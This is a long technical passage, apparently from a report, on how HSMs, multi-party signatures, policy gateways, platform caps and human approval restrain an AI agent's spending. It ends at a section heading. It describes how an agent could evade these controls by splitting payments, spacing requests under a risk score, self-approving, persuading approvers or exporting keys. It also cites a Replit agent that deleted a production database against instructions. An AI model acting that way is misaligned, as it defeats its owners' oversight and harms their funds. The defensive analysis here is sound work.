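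Someone used a false certificate for Google to intercept the connections of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. The intruder had tampered with the logs, which were kept on the same servers that issued the certificates, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues couldn't establish how many false certificates existed. A signature count kept inside the HSM would at least have shown whether any signatures were missing from the records. In 2026, 15 years after the incident, Sambrook and Sovio reproduced the same weakness in tests with an AI agent as the authorized caller.

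### Flaws in the command interface

An attacker can also extract a key from an HSM without damaging its casing. In 2003, Jolyon Clulow showed that certain sequences of valid PKCS#11 commands could make a device reveal a key it was supposed to protect. Each command was harmless alone, but the standard allowed a key to have conflicting uses. In 2010, Matteo Bortolozzo and colleagues tested 17 commercial devices, mostly smartcards and USB tokens, with a tool they had built to search for such sequences automatically. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight offered very limited functions.

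Those results describe old products, and careful configuration can rule out the conflicts. Programming errors are a separate risk. In 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of Ledger's security team showed that flaws in one manufacturer's HSM let an attacker extract all its secrets without logging in. The manufacturer released a fix. An agent that can send any command to an HSM has far more opportunity to find such flaws than one that can only submit a payment to a server, so the company should not give the agent access to the full set of commands.

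### Side channels in certified chips

A side channel is a physical effect, such as electromagnetic emissions, that reveals something about a secret while a device is using it. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack that recovers ECDSA keys, the type that ordinary Ethereum accounts use, from chips made by Infineon. The duration of one step in the chip's calculation depended on secret values, and the chip's emissions revealed that duration. According to NinjaLab, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security evaluations.

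The affected products included YubiHSM 2 devices (small HSMs) with firmware older than 2.4.0, as well as older YubiKey 5 devices, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-45678* (2024). The attack requires physical access and equipment that NinjaLab priced at about €11,000. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes later work at the security firm NCC Group to reproduce the attack. Infineon has fixed the flaw, but the firmware on existing YubiKeys can't be updated, so owners have to replace them.

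As with the physical attacks on TEEs, the danger comes from the operator, not the agent. A counterparty who receives a key attestation should therefore check that the HSM's model and firmware aren't affected.

### Approving data that the owner cannot read

A hardware wallet can show the recipient and amount of a simple transfer. To show them for a payment through a smart contract, it needs a description of the contract's functions, and Bound has written one for its own transactions. Without a description, the owner may see only a hash or a string of code and has to trust the computer that sent it, as Bybit's signers did.

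People also approve dangerous requests that they can partly read. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) tested how 30 people responded to eight simulated requests from MetaMask, a software wallet. Most participants had used wallets for over a year. Of the 30, 40% would have signed a phishing request, 43% a request from a suspicious contract, and 43% an ordinary spending permission, so they barely distinguished the dangerous requests from the ordinary one. They rated a permission for unlimited spending the riskiest of the eight, yet 40% would have signed it. The sample was small, nobody had money at stake, and the results might differ on a hardware wallet.

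Better explanations seem to help. In a larger experiment with 128 people, Qin and Duan found that those who saw plain-language descriptions and warnings identified risky requests more accurately than those who used an ordinary wallet screen. The description shown to the company's co-signer has to come from software that the agent can't change. The co-signer also needs a copy of the $7,000 invoice that didn't come through the agent, because an address can be displayed correctly and still belong to a fraudulent supplier.

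## Multi-party computation: signatures that need several parties

An HSM keeps the whole payment key in one device, so anyone who can send it commands, or load one of its backups, can spend the money. Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties sign together while each holds only a piece of the key. For example, the agent's server, the finance department and an outside firm could each hold a piece, and any two of them could sign.

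### Splitting a secret

The usual way to divide a key is a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a line but one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The secret is f(0). The first party receives f(1) = 10, the second f(2) = 13 ≡ 2, and the third f(3) = 16 ≡ 5. Any two parties can recover the secret, 7, from their shares. The first and second compute 2·10 − 2 = 18 ≡ 7, and the second and third compute 3·2 − 2·5 = −4 ≡ 7.

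A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The first party knows that the line has the value 10 at x = 1, but for every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope gives a line through that point. The dealer picked the slope at random, so all 11 secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power the party has.

Real systems replace 11 with a prime of more than 75 digits. To require three parties instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a scheme that requires t of n parties uses a polynomial of degree t − 1.

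### One signature from several parties

In a threshold signature, each party computes part of the signature from its own share of the payment key, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature. With secret sharing alone, the parties would have to bring their shares together to sign, and the computer that rebuilt the key could keep a copy.

This is easiest with Schnorr signatures. A single Schnorr signer picks a fresh secret number r, called a nonce, and computes

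z = r + c·s,

where s is the private key and c is a hash that depends on the message. In the example, the first two parties recover the secret as 2·10 − 1·2, so their shares have weights of 2 and −1. Suppose their nonces are 3 and 5, and c is 4. The first party computes 3 + 4·2·10 = 83 ≡ 6, and the second computes 5 + 4·(−1)·2 = −3 ≡ 8. Their parts add up to 14 ≡ 3. Someone with the whole key and a nonce of 8 would get the same result, since 8 + 4·7 = 36 ≡ 3, but neither party ever learned that the key was 7.

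*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical protocol based on this idea. A coordinator passes messages between the signers but needs no secrets.

1. In round one, each signer creates two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ. It keeps them secret and sends the coordinator a public commitment to each, from which nobody can feasibly calculate the nonce.
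2. In round two, the coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. Each signer checks that its own commitments are on the list, computes its part of the signature, and deletes its nonces.
3. The coordinator adds the parts, checks the result against the group's public key, and publishes the signature.

The part that each signer computes in round two is

zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + c·λᵢ·sᵢ,

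where sᵢ is the signer's share and λᵢ is its weight. The new element is ρᵢ, a hash that covers the message and everyone's commitments. It ties each part to one message and one group of signers. In some earlier schemes, an attacker could open many signing sessions at once and combine the parts into a signature that nobody had approved.

Signers have to delete their nonces after use because reusing one can let other participants calculate the signer's key share. Here too, a signer in a TEE needs protection against restarts from an old state, or its host could make it reuse a nonce.

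A dealer can hand out the shares, as in the example, but the dealer then knows the whole key and everyone has to trust it to delete its copy. The alternative is distributed key generation, in which each party picks a random number and deals shares of it to the others. Each party adds up the shares it receives. The key is the sum of all the random numbers, and nobody knows it.

### Why ECDSA is harder

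FROST can produce signatures for Solana, a blockchain that uses a Schnorr-type scheme called Ed25519. Ordinary Ethereum accounts accept only ECDSA, in which the signer computes

z = k⁻¹·(h + r·s),

where k is the secret nonce, h is the hash of the payment, and r is a public number derived from k. In the Schnorr formula, secrets are only added together or multiplied by public numbers, so each party can work on its own share. ECDSA multiplies two secrets, the key and the inverse of the nonce. If two parties have pieces s₁ and s₂ of the key, and u₁ and u₂ of the inverse, the product is

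(u₁ + u₂)(s₁ + s₂) = u₁s₁ + u₁s₂ + u₂s₁ + u₂s₂.

Each party can compute one of these terms alone, but the middle two combine one party's secret with the other's. The parties also have to invert the nonce without either of them knowing it.

One solution is a type of encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The first party encrypts its piece, and the second multiplies the encrypted number by its own piece without seeing the first party's. But a dishonest party can send a specially chosen number so that the reply leaks the other's secret. Each party therefore has to prove that its messages are well formed without revealing their contents, and these proofs are easy to implement incorrectly.

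Threshold ECDSA can also be slow. MetaMask's *Design server wallets* gives a signing time of 4 to 5 seconds when five nodes share the key, and recommends TEEs for agents' wallets partly for this reason.

### Where the spending limit applies

The cryptography enforces only that at least t of the n parties took part. It doesn't check the payment amount, so the $50,000 daily cap holds only if co-signers check each payment against it before they compute their parts of the signature. Connolly and colleagues recommend such checks so that signers don't become "signing oracles" for arbitrary messages. A co-signer also has to receive the whole payment and hash it itself, for the same reason an HSM does.

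Any t parties that don't check the cap can together sign whatever they like, so at least n − t + 1 of the n parties must apply it. If the agent and an outside firm share a key that requires both of them, only the firm has to check. If the agent is one of three parties and any two can sign, both of the others must check. Otherwise the agent could exceed the cap by signing with, for example, a finance department whose server approves everything.

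If each co-signer counts only the payments it helped to sign, the agent can exceed the overall limit by dividing its payments between them. Like two HSMs, the co-signers need either a shared total or a limit of $25,000 each.

The cryptography also can't apply the $5,000 threshold, because the number of required parties doesn't change with the amount. A co-signer has to withhold its part of the signature on a $7,000 payment until a person approves it.

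Bound classifies MPC approval as agent-independent because independent parties have to authorize each action. That label fits a co-signing server with fixed rules that the agent can't change, but not human co-signers who read the agent's explanations.

### Comparison with signatures checked by a contract

The alternative is a smart contract that checks a separate signature from each approver.

| | Threshold signature | Separate signatures checked by a contract |
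|---|---|---|
| Network fee | The same as for one signer | Rises with each signature |
| Where it works | Any chain that accepts the type of signature | Chains that support such contracts |
| What outsiders see | One public key and one signature | The approvers' addresses, how many must sign, and who signed |
| What applies the $50,000 cap | The co-signers' own computers | The contract, if its code includes the cap |
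| Removing an approver | Happens in private, and old shares may survive | Happens in public and takes effect at once |

Ethereum charges for at least 21,000 units of computation per transaction. Each ECDSA signature that a contract checks adds at least 3,000, and the rest of the contract's code adds more. These fees matter for an agent that makes many small payments, but hardly at all for one paying a $7,000 invoice.

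A threshold signature by three separate firms looks exactly like a signature by one person with an ordinary key. A company may prefer this because it doesn't reveal to competitors or thieves who approves its payments. But it also means a counterparty can't tell from the blockchain whether the company uses MPC. The counterparty has to rely on an audit, on statements from the co-signers, or on attestations if the co-signers run in TEEs.

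### Cobo's wallet for agents

Cobo, a company that stores cryptocurrency for clients, launched an MPC wallet for AI agents in April 2026. MPost's *Cobo Introduces AI-Focused Agentic Wallet To Enable Secure Autonomous Blockchain Transactions* described the wallet's security as mathematically enforced and counted TEEs among the alternatives that rely heavily on software. Cobo's documentation supports the claim of mathematical enforcement for the key, but not for the spending limits.

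According to Cobo's *MPC model*, the agent's machine and Cobo each hold one share of a key, and both must take part in every payment the agent makes. If the owner pairs the wallet with a phone app, the phone and Cobo form a second group, which signs payments the owner starts. Neither the agent nor Cobo can move money alone, but Cobo can block any payment because it is in both groups. The wallet's terms of service also let Cobo freeze an account without notice if it suspects fraud (Cobo, 2026).

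Before Cobo adds its part of a signature, its servers check that the agent has permission for this type of operation and that the payment meets the owner's rules and stays within rolling spending limits. Cobo's *Technical architecture* states that the agent's software can't bypass these checks. MPC supports that claim, since the agent can't produce a signature without Cobo. But the cryptography doesn't force Cobo to apply the limits, which depend on its servers and staff. An attacker who controlled both Cobo's co-signer and the agent's machine could sign a payment of any size.

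The wallet fits the company's rules well if the operator accepts that dependence. The owner can set a limit per transaction, a daily limit, and an amount above which payments wait for approval. According to Cobo's *What is a pact*, the limits use a sliding window, and the system reserves each payment's amount as it checks the limit, so two simultaneous payments can't both use the same remaining allowance.

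Until the owner pairs the phone, the agent owns the wallet and has no spending limits, and Cobo advises against keeping real money in it. After pairing, the agent drafts a "pact" for each task, including the task's limits, and the owner approves, edits or rejects it. Because an agent could propose generous limits and give a persuasive reason for them, the company should put its $10,000 and $50,000 caps in the wallet-wide settings, which apply to every pact. If a pact and the settings differ, the stricter rule applies.

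As with Coinbase's wallets, the owner can export the complete private key and bypass the limits. According to Cobo's terms, the owner can do this without the company's cooperation. One share of a two-party key isn't enough to rebuild it, and Cobo doesn't explain where the rest comes from. A counterparty would need to know, because anyone who can obtain the missing material may be able to sign without Cobo.

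Cobo advertises that only the human can fully recover the key, but its *Key export* mentions an export command in the command-line tool that agents use. Before relying on the limits, an operator should test whether the agent can run that command without approval.

### How independent the parties are

A threshold signature is secure only if an attacker controls fewer than t parties. Suppose any two of three can sign, and each has a 1% chance of compromise during a year. If these events are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least two shares is

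3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 1 in 3,400. A single key under the same conditions has a risk of 1 in 100.

This calculation is too optimistic if the agent holds one of the shares, because a worst-case estimate should treat that share as already compromised. The attacker then needs only one of the other two, and the chance is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, about 67 times higher. If the agent and one co-signer must both sign, the chance under the same assumption is 1%.

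Independence between the shares matters even more. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single event, such as the theft of an administrator's password, exposes all three shares, that risk alone is more than three times the calculated 0.000298.

Multichain ran a bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains, and used MPC to protect the assets. But all the MPC servers ran in the personal cloud account of its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, according to a company statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). After Chinese police took him away on May 21, 2023, the team found that the people who operated the servers could no longer log in.

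In early July, about $130 million left the bridge in what the team called an abnormal transfer by an unknown party. A few days later, Zhaojun's sister moved about $107 million more, which the team described as an attempt to preserve the funds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*. Liquidators later pursued the stolen assets, and The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* reports a court order that kept $63 million frozen. The freeze was possible only because the money was in a stablecoin whose issuer can block addresses.

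One of Multichain's customers, the Fantom Foundation, won about $2.2 million in damages in Singapore. The foundation argued that the user agreement had promised decentralized MPC nodes that no one person could control. According to the judgment, Multichain had publicly admitted that its chief executive had ultimate control. Users couldn't have discovered this from the blockchain, because the signatures looked the same whoever ran the servers. A counterparty should ask who can log in to each co-signer's machine and who owns the cloud account it runs in.

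### BitForge, TSSHOCK and later flaws

A mistake in the protocol's software can let a single dishonest party obtain the whole key. In August 2023, researchers at Fireblocks, a company that sells MPC wallets, disclosed a group of such flaws under the name BitForge. The flaws affected more than 15 wallet providers and software projects that used threshold ECDSA.

One flaw affected implementations of the GG18 and GG20 protocols, in which each party chooses an encryption key for the multiplication step. The software didn't check that the large number in this key had no small factors. A dishonest party could choose a number with small factors and learn part of another party's secret from each signature. In the worst cases, 16 signatures were enough to recover the private key. The fix required each party to prove that its number was well formed.

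The other flaw was in versions of Lindell17, a two-party protocol. An attacker could send messages that made signing succeed or fail depending on one bit of the other party's secret. Some wallets kept signing after a failure, so the attacker could learn the key bit by bit in a few hundred attempts. Wallets can prevent this by refusing to use the key again after a suspicious failure, or by adding a proof that detects the bad message.

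The same month, the security firm Verichains presented TSSHOCK, a set of three attacks on another proof used in threshold ECDSA software. Some programs joined several numbers before hashing them without clearly marking where each one ended, so different inputs could produce the same hash. Others repeated the proof too few times, which let a cheater pass by guessing. Verichains extracted full keys in one or two signing sessions, and the other parties saw nothing unusual. Developers fixed the encoding and restored the missing repetitions.

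Schnorr-based systems have had problems too. In February 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits reported a flaw in how several programs, including some that implemented FROST, generated shared keys. One participant could secretly use a polynomial of higher degree than the group had agreed on, which raised the number of shares needed to sign. The participant couldn't steal the money but could make it impossible to spend. The fix was a simple check on the length of each participant's commitments.

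These flaws matter particularly for AI agents. If the agent's machine holds a share, as in Cobo's design, an agent that can run commands might replace the signing software and become the dishonest party. The spending cap is then independent of the agent only if the co-signer's software implements every check correctly. Circle's *Agent Wallets* describes a two-party design in which the agent never has access to a share. An operator can get similar protection by keeping the agent's share on a separate machine that accepts only payment requests.

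### Refusals, lost shares and refresh

A co-signer that can block a forbidden payment can also block a legitimate one. In FROST, every signer chosen for a session has to complete it. If a signer sends an invalid signature share, the coordinator can identify it by checking the share against that signer's public key. If a signer sends nothing, there is no share to check, so the application has to detect the missing response and start again with a different signer. This is possible when any two of three parties can sign, but not when there are only two and both must sign. If each party is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, a two-of-three arrangement is unavailable about 0.03% of the time and a two-of-two arrangement about 2%.

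Losing shares permanently is worse, because if too few remain, nobody can move the money. Cobo's *Key share backup and recovery* recommends that owners back up the phone's share in both a cloud account and a local file, protected by a passphrase. Without the passphrase, nobody can restore the share from either copy. Each backup is also another target for thieves, and an agent that can read the owner's cloud files and stored passwords might obtain the phone's share.

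Parties can replace their shares without changing the key or the account's address. In the example, they could add a line that passes through zero, such as g(x) = 5x. Its values at 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 10 and 4 modulo 11, so the shares 10, 2 and 5 become 4, 1 and 9. The first two new shares still recover the secret, since 2·4 − 1 = 7. But the first party's old share and the second party's new one give 2·10 − 1 = 19 ≡ 8 instead of 7. In practice, each party contributes its own random line so that nobody controls the result.

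After a refresh, an attacker who stole one old share has to start again. But this protection depends on the parties deleting their old shares, and a counterparty can't verify that they did. If two former co-signers kept theirs, they could still rebuild the key. The only sure way to exclude them is to move the money to an account with a new key.

### NIST's call for threshold schemes

A counterparty can check an HSM against FIPS 140-3, but no comparable standard exists for threshold signatures. FROST's specification is informational and is labelled "not a standard". In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited researchers to submit threshold schemes for public analysis. Brandao and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, expect the process to produce a report on the submissions, which may recommend next steps, but the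 process won't directly produce a standard.

By mid-October, teams had presented their plans in three rounds, with 26, 10 and 24 written previews. NIST's list of previews includes FROST and at least seven proposals for threshold ECDSA. Several others, unlike FROST, use signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Full submissions must include a technical specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. As of November 2026, NIST had not confirmed their deadlines. Until the analysis is done, a company that advertises an MPC wallet should name the protocol, the software library and its version, so that a counterparty can check them for known flaws.

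## Off-chain controls: policy servers, platform limits and human approval

Smart contracts, HSMs and multi-party computation control cryptographic signatures, but most of what an agent does needs no signature. Agents send emails, change customer records, pay by card and publish code through ordinary servers that accept a password or an access token. An off-chain control is any check that these servers, or people, make without relying on a blockchain, special hardware or cryptography. These controls provide most of the restraint on agents, even when an agent's payments are on a blockchain, because the same agent usually reads email and updates the accounts too.

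Many off-chain controls are older than AI agents. A database account can let the agent read tables but not delete them. A code-hosting service can require a second person to review a change before publishing it, and a card issuer can decline any charge over $10,000. Each of these checks happens where the action takes effect, so the agent can't avoid it by writing its own script. But each covers only one system, so a company whose agent uses twenty systems has to keep twenty sets of settings correct.

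### A payment through a policy gateway

A policy gateway is a server between the agent and the systems it uses, which lets the company keep its rules in one place. The gateway consults a policy engine, a program that compares a request with written rules and returns an answer such as "allow" or "deny". Two well-known engines are Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source project, and Cedar, which AWS released. If the company pays its suppliers through a bank, the $7,000 invoice might take this route:

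1. The agent's software sends the gateway a tool call with the recipient, the amount and the invoice number.
2. The gateway identifies the agent from a credential issued to it, not from a name written in the call.
3. The gateway adds facts from its own records, such as the total paid in the last 24 hours and whether a person has approved this payment.
4. The policy engine evaluates the rules and returns its answer.
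5. If the answer is "allow", the gateway adds the amount to the total and sends the payment to the bank with the company's credentials. Otherwise it returns an error or refers the request to a person.
6. The gateway logs the request and the answer.

Only the gateway has the bank credentials, so a payment that skips the gateway fails at the bank. Fernandez's proposed gateway design, the Agent Control Protocol, also issues a single-use token for each approved request, so the agent cannot use one approval for two payments.

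Unlike a smart contract, a gateway can also compare the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and block payment for goods that never arrived.

### The company's rule as a policy

In Cedar, the company's limits might look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"payments",
    action == Action::"pay",
    resource in Suppliers::"approved"
)
when {
    context.amount > 0 &&
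    context.amount <= 10000 &&
    context.spentLast24Hours + context.amount <= 50000 &&
    (context.amount <= 5000 || context.approvedByPerson)
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is what the action affects, and the context holds the other facts. One line requires a positive amount because a payment of −$40,000 could otherwise lower the running total.

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. A developer could lose this protection by writing one rule that permits all payments and a second that forbids those over $10,000. Cedar ignores any rule it can't evaluate, so if a request arrived without an amount, Cedar would skip the second rule and allow the payment under the first. Under the policy above, Cedar would refuse the same request because no other rule permits it.

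The gateway must also be careful about where it gets the context. If it copies "approvedByPerson" from the agent's tool call, the agent can approve its own payment by writing "true". The gateway must send the bank the same amount that the engine checked.

### Patterns across many requests

A policy engine of this kind keeps no record of earlier requests, so it can apply the $50,000 cap only because the gateway supplies the total. Fernandez sent OPA ten identical transfers, and it allowed all ten. When the test supplied a count of earlier requests, OPA correctly blocked the later transfers. But other software had to keep that count, and nothing in OPA ensured that the check and the update happened together. The gateway therefore has to lock the total while it decides on a payment. Otherwise, two payments that arrive at the same moment could both use the same remaining allowance.

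Fernandez's own engine keeps a history and gives each request a risk score. It approves scores up to 39, refers scores from 40 to 69 to a person, and refuses anything higher. The 500 individually valid requests in the test were all transfers with a base score of 35. From the third request on, the engine added 15 points for repetition, raising the score to 50. From the eleventh, it added another 20 for high volume, raising the score to 70. After three refusals, it blocked the agent altogether. In total, the engine approved 2 transfers, referred 8 to a person, and stopped the other 490.

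All 500 requests had the same timestamp, so the test represents a sudden burst. An agent that spaced out its requests would do better, because the repetition rule looks back only five minutes. If it made the same $9,000 transfer every three minutes, its score would stay at 35 and it would move about $4.3 million a day. In another of Fernandez's tests, an attacker who knew the scoring formula kept every request below the level that triggers a review, although a separate monitor detected that refusals and referrals were becoming rarer. Scores like these can catch unusual behavior that a spending cap allows, but the company still needs a cap on the total amount transferred.

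The designer also has to decide which requests to count together. An early version of Fernandez's engine counted all of an agent's requests together, and eleven harmless data reads caused it to refuse an unrelated transfer that it would otherwise have referred to a person. A later version fixed this by counting each combination of agent, action and resource separately, but an agent that spreads its payments over many accounts now starts a new count with each one. Because each agent also has its own count, five agents under stricter settings got ten transfers approved, two each, before the engine intervened. If several agents share the company's account, the $50,000 total has to cover all of them.

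Strict responses to suspicious requests can also block legitimate work. When Fernandez simulated planted instructions that made an agent attempt forbidden transfers, the third refusal triggered a block on everything the agent did, including harmless tasks. This contains an attack, but it may also let anyone who can plant text in the agent's input stop the agent from working for a while.

### Limits held by a platform

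The company can also rely on limits that a bank, exchange or other platform applies on its own servers. Coinbase announced such limits, called Agent Controls, on November 11, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). They apply to Coinbase for Agents, a service launched in June that lets an AI agent trade through its owner's Coinbase account.

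The owner can set a maximum value for each order and for all orders in any 24 hours. Coinbase checks every new or edited order against both limits and refuses any it can't value. The owner can also choose a percentage loss at which the agent must stop trading. The Paypers reports that only the owner can change these settings, through an account protected by a password and a second login step.

The company can set its $10,000 and $50,000 limits with these controls, but there are some gaps. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so a purchase at the market price can cost more than the estimate. The limits don't apply to closing a position, so an agent could close a very large futures position on a bad day despite the $50,000 cap. There are also no limits until the owner sets them.

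Coinbase gives the agent no tool for withdrawing money, which may protect the owner more than the caps do. The agent can still make payments of up to $5 each for data from a short list of providers. An owner can tell the agent to spend at most $20 on research, but Coinbase warns that its servers don't enforce this limit. Whether the agent asks for confirmation before trading also depends on the app. In Coinbase's tests, Claude showed the order in the chat and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed it in one step.

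AI providers also offer caps on the bill for running the model. An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill without making a single payment. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls that look similar in the settings. A spend alert sends a notification and lets requests continue, while a hard limit makes further requests fail. If only an alert is set at $50,000, spending can continue past that amount until someone sees the notification and acts.

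Even the hard limits are approximate, because providers take time to add up usage. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed the configured amount. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* advises customers to set the cap below the most they can afford, because they must pay for any excess. Google had no such cap for its Gemini models until March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). A small overrun matters little on a monthly bill, but a payment gateway can't rely on delayed totals, because one late update could let several $10,000 payments through.

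### Human approval

When rules can't settle a request, the gateway can send it to a person for approval. Some products require approval for every request. Stripe, a payments company, launched an agent wallet in which the user approves each purchase, and planned to add rules for automatic spending, according to *Stripe launches agent wallet for AI purchases with user approval*.

People soon tire of approving every payment, a problem that sysdesign-wiki, a collection of engineering notes, also raises about Stripe's wallet. If an employee reviews 100 payments a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, the employee will see a fraudulent payment about once every ten working days, and approving without reading will be correct 99.9% of the time. The company's $5,000 threshold helps by keeping small payments out of the queue, but an agent can split a large payment to stay below it.

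An approver, like the co-signer with a hardware wallet, needs information that didn't come through the agent. The gateway can build the approval screen from the payment request and the company's supplier records. It can also show whether the supplier's bank details have changed since the last payment, which is a common sign of invoice fraud.

An agent can also try to persuade managers to approve a payment by describing it as urgent, answering objections, or asking a different manager after a refusal. The gateway can limit this by recording each refusal against the invoice number, so that a second manager sees the first one's decision. It should also tie each approval to one recipient and amount and give it an expiry time, so that the agent can't use approval for one payment to make another.

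All of this assumes that a person gives the approval. In the agent wallet tests that Jungco reported, people did not reliably keep control of the approval steps.

### Gateways that check a proof

A policy engine must determine whether an action complies, so it suits rules that a program can decide quickly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives this work to the agent. In this design, every tool call goes through a gateway called the Airlock, and the agent must attach a mathematical proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract. The Airlock derives the statement to prove from the contract, a model of what each tool does, and the information available to the agent, so the agent can't substitute an easier statement. A small program then checks the proof, and the call runs only if every step is valid. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which may take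 a long search.

The paper's example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The contract caps spending at €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the call fails because no rating supports the booking and so no valid proof exists. A planted email then tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the call to send it also fails. The Airlock checks only what each call would do, so it can block both calls without detecting the commission or the planted email.

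Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold throughout execution for any agent, including a malicious one. The proof assumes that the proof checker and the Airlock's software are correct, that the Airlock blocks every other route from the agent to the outside world, and that the models of the tools are accurate. If the model of a payment tool leaves out a fee, for example, the agent can prove that a payment fits the budget when it doesn't. The parties use remote attestation to check which software is running, so the attacks on TEEs are a risk here too.

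Some terms still depend on judgment. In the travel example, an AI model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and the contract treats its rating as true. The agent can't change a rating by asking again, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. But misleading photos could lead the model to give a bad hotel a 7, and every later proof would rely on that rating.

The design also partly addresses Schneider's point that a monitor can't make a seller deliver. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it when the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

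A proof would add little for the company's spending limits, because a policy engine can do the arithmetic at once. Proofs would be more useful for a rule such as "the account must be able to meet its debts even if prices fall by 30%". It may be hard to write a program that checks this rule for every possible portfolio, but an agent might be able to prove that one particular trade satisfies it.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes proofs that outsiders could check as well. The method turns a rule into a formula that equals zero when the rule holds and is positive when it doesn't. "And" becomes addition, since a sum of numbers that are never negative is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication. Let a be the amount and s the earlier spending, let p be 1 if a person has approved and 0 if not, and let F(condition) be 0 if the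 condition is true and 1 if it is false. The company's rule is then

V = F(a ≤ 10,000) + F(s + a ≤ 50,000) + F(a ≤ 5,000) · (p − 1)².

For the $7,000 invoice with $20,000 already spent, V is 0 + 0 + 1·1 = 1 without approval and 0 + 0 + 1·0 = 0 with it. A cryptographic proof system can produce a short certificate that V is zero. The verifier can check the certificate without repeating the calculation or trusting the agent, and the numbers can stay secret. A supplier could in principle confirm that a payment stayed within the daily cap without seeing the company's other payments.

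As Gabbay notes, such a certificate doesn't show that the rule is the right one. It also covers only the numbers entered. If the company can enter s = 0 every time, it can hide any amount of earlier spending, so the total has to come from a record the company can't rewrite. The certificate also prevents nothing unless the bank refuses payments without one. The paper is a proposal and leaves auditing and deployment questions to a full implementation.

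### Whether an off-chain control can be agent-independent

Coinbase's caps show that not every off-chain control is agent-influenceable, though people often assume so because someone can change a server's settings and an agent may be able to persuade that person to do it. The agent can place orders, but its orders don't change the limit, and it has no tool for editing the settings. By Bound's three-part test, the cap is agent-independent for the orders it covers, provided that the agent can't use the owner's login. That condition may fail if the agent controls a browser in which the owner is signed in, can read the owner's login codes, or can convince customer support that it is the owner.

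| Off-chain control | Can the agent weaken it? | Can the operator change it unseen? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gateway on a server that the agent administers | Yes | Yes |
| Policy gateway on a server that the agent can't reach | Only by persuading whoever edits the rules | Yes |
| Coinbase's order limits | Only by using the owner's login or persuading someone who can change them | Yes |
| Approval by an employee | Yes, by misleading or persuading the employee | Yes |
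| Airlock that a trusted third party runs | No, if the paper's assumptions hold | No, if the attestation is sound |

The last column matters to a counterparty. If the company only wants to restrain its own agent, a well-configured server cap may work as well as a smart contract. But a supplier that ships goods on credit can't see the cap or any change to it. Coinbase lets the agent read its current limits, but a supplier that asks the agent has to trust its answer. A statement signed by Coinbase would be better evidence, although it would describe the limit only at the time of signing.

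### Misconfiguration, exposed credentials and silent change

Off-chain controls often fail because their settings don't do what the operator expects. Each of Google Cloud's spending caps covers one service in one project. If someone lifts a cap after it has stopped spending, it won't do so again that month unless they also raise the amount. Moving the project to another billing account deletes its caps, and if one was blocking requests, the requests resume. An employee who reorganizes the company's billing accounts could therefore remove a safeguard without opening its settings.

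Controls also fail when the agent has credentials that it shouldn't. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's production database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. The instruction was only text, and the agent had access to the live data. Replit then separated development databases from production ones. An agent can also bypass a gateway if an old bank key remains in a settings file that it can read. Coinbase warns that deleting an agent's instructions or clearing its chat doesn't end its access, which the owner has to revoke in the account's security settings.

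A platform can also change what a control does. When OpenAI introduced monthly caps for projects in April 2024, its settings page stated that requests over the limit would fail, as the programmer Willison noted in *OpenAI*. Customers later complained on the company's forum, in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, that OpenAI had turned the separate organization-wide cap into an alert without notice. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer's team planned to monitor spending itself and restrict a project's models at the threshold, because this seemed the only way to replicate a hard limit. OpenAI added hard limits for both projects and organizations on July 22, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Until then, a company that had set a cap in 2024 and never checked it could have been running its agents without one.

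The company can check that a limit still works by having its gateway attempt a $10,001 payment between two of its own accounts every day and alert someone if the payment succeeds. It can also keep its policies in a system that records every edit and requires a second person to approve it, which makes a change harder to hide from the company's own staff. An outsider would still need access to those records to see the change.

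## Combining mechanisms and estimating the remaining loss

Every mechanism leaves gaps, so a company with a lot of money at stake would probably combine several. The company in the example could send its agent's payments through a policy gateway, a signer in a TEE, a co-signer at an outside firm, and a smart contract with the two caps. Some loss would still be possible, so anyone relying on the design needs an estimate of how much.

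### One design with four layers

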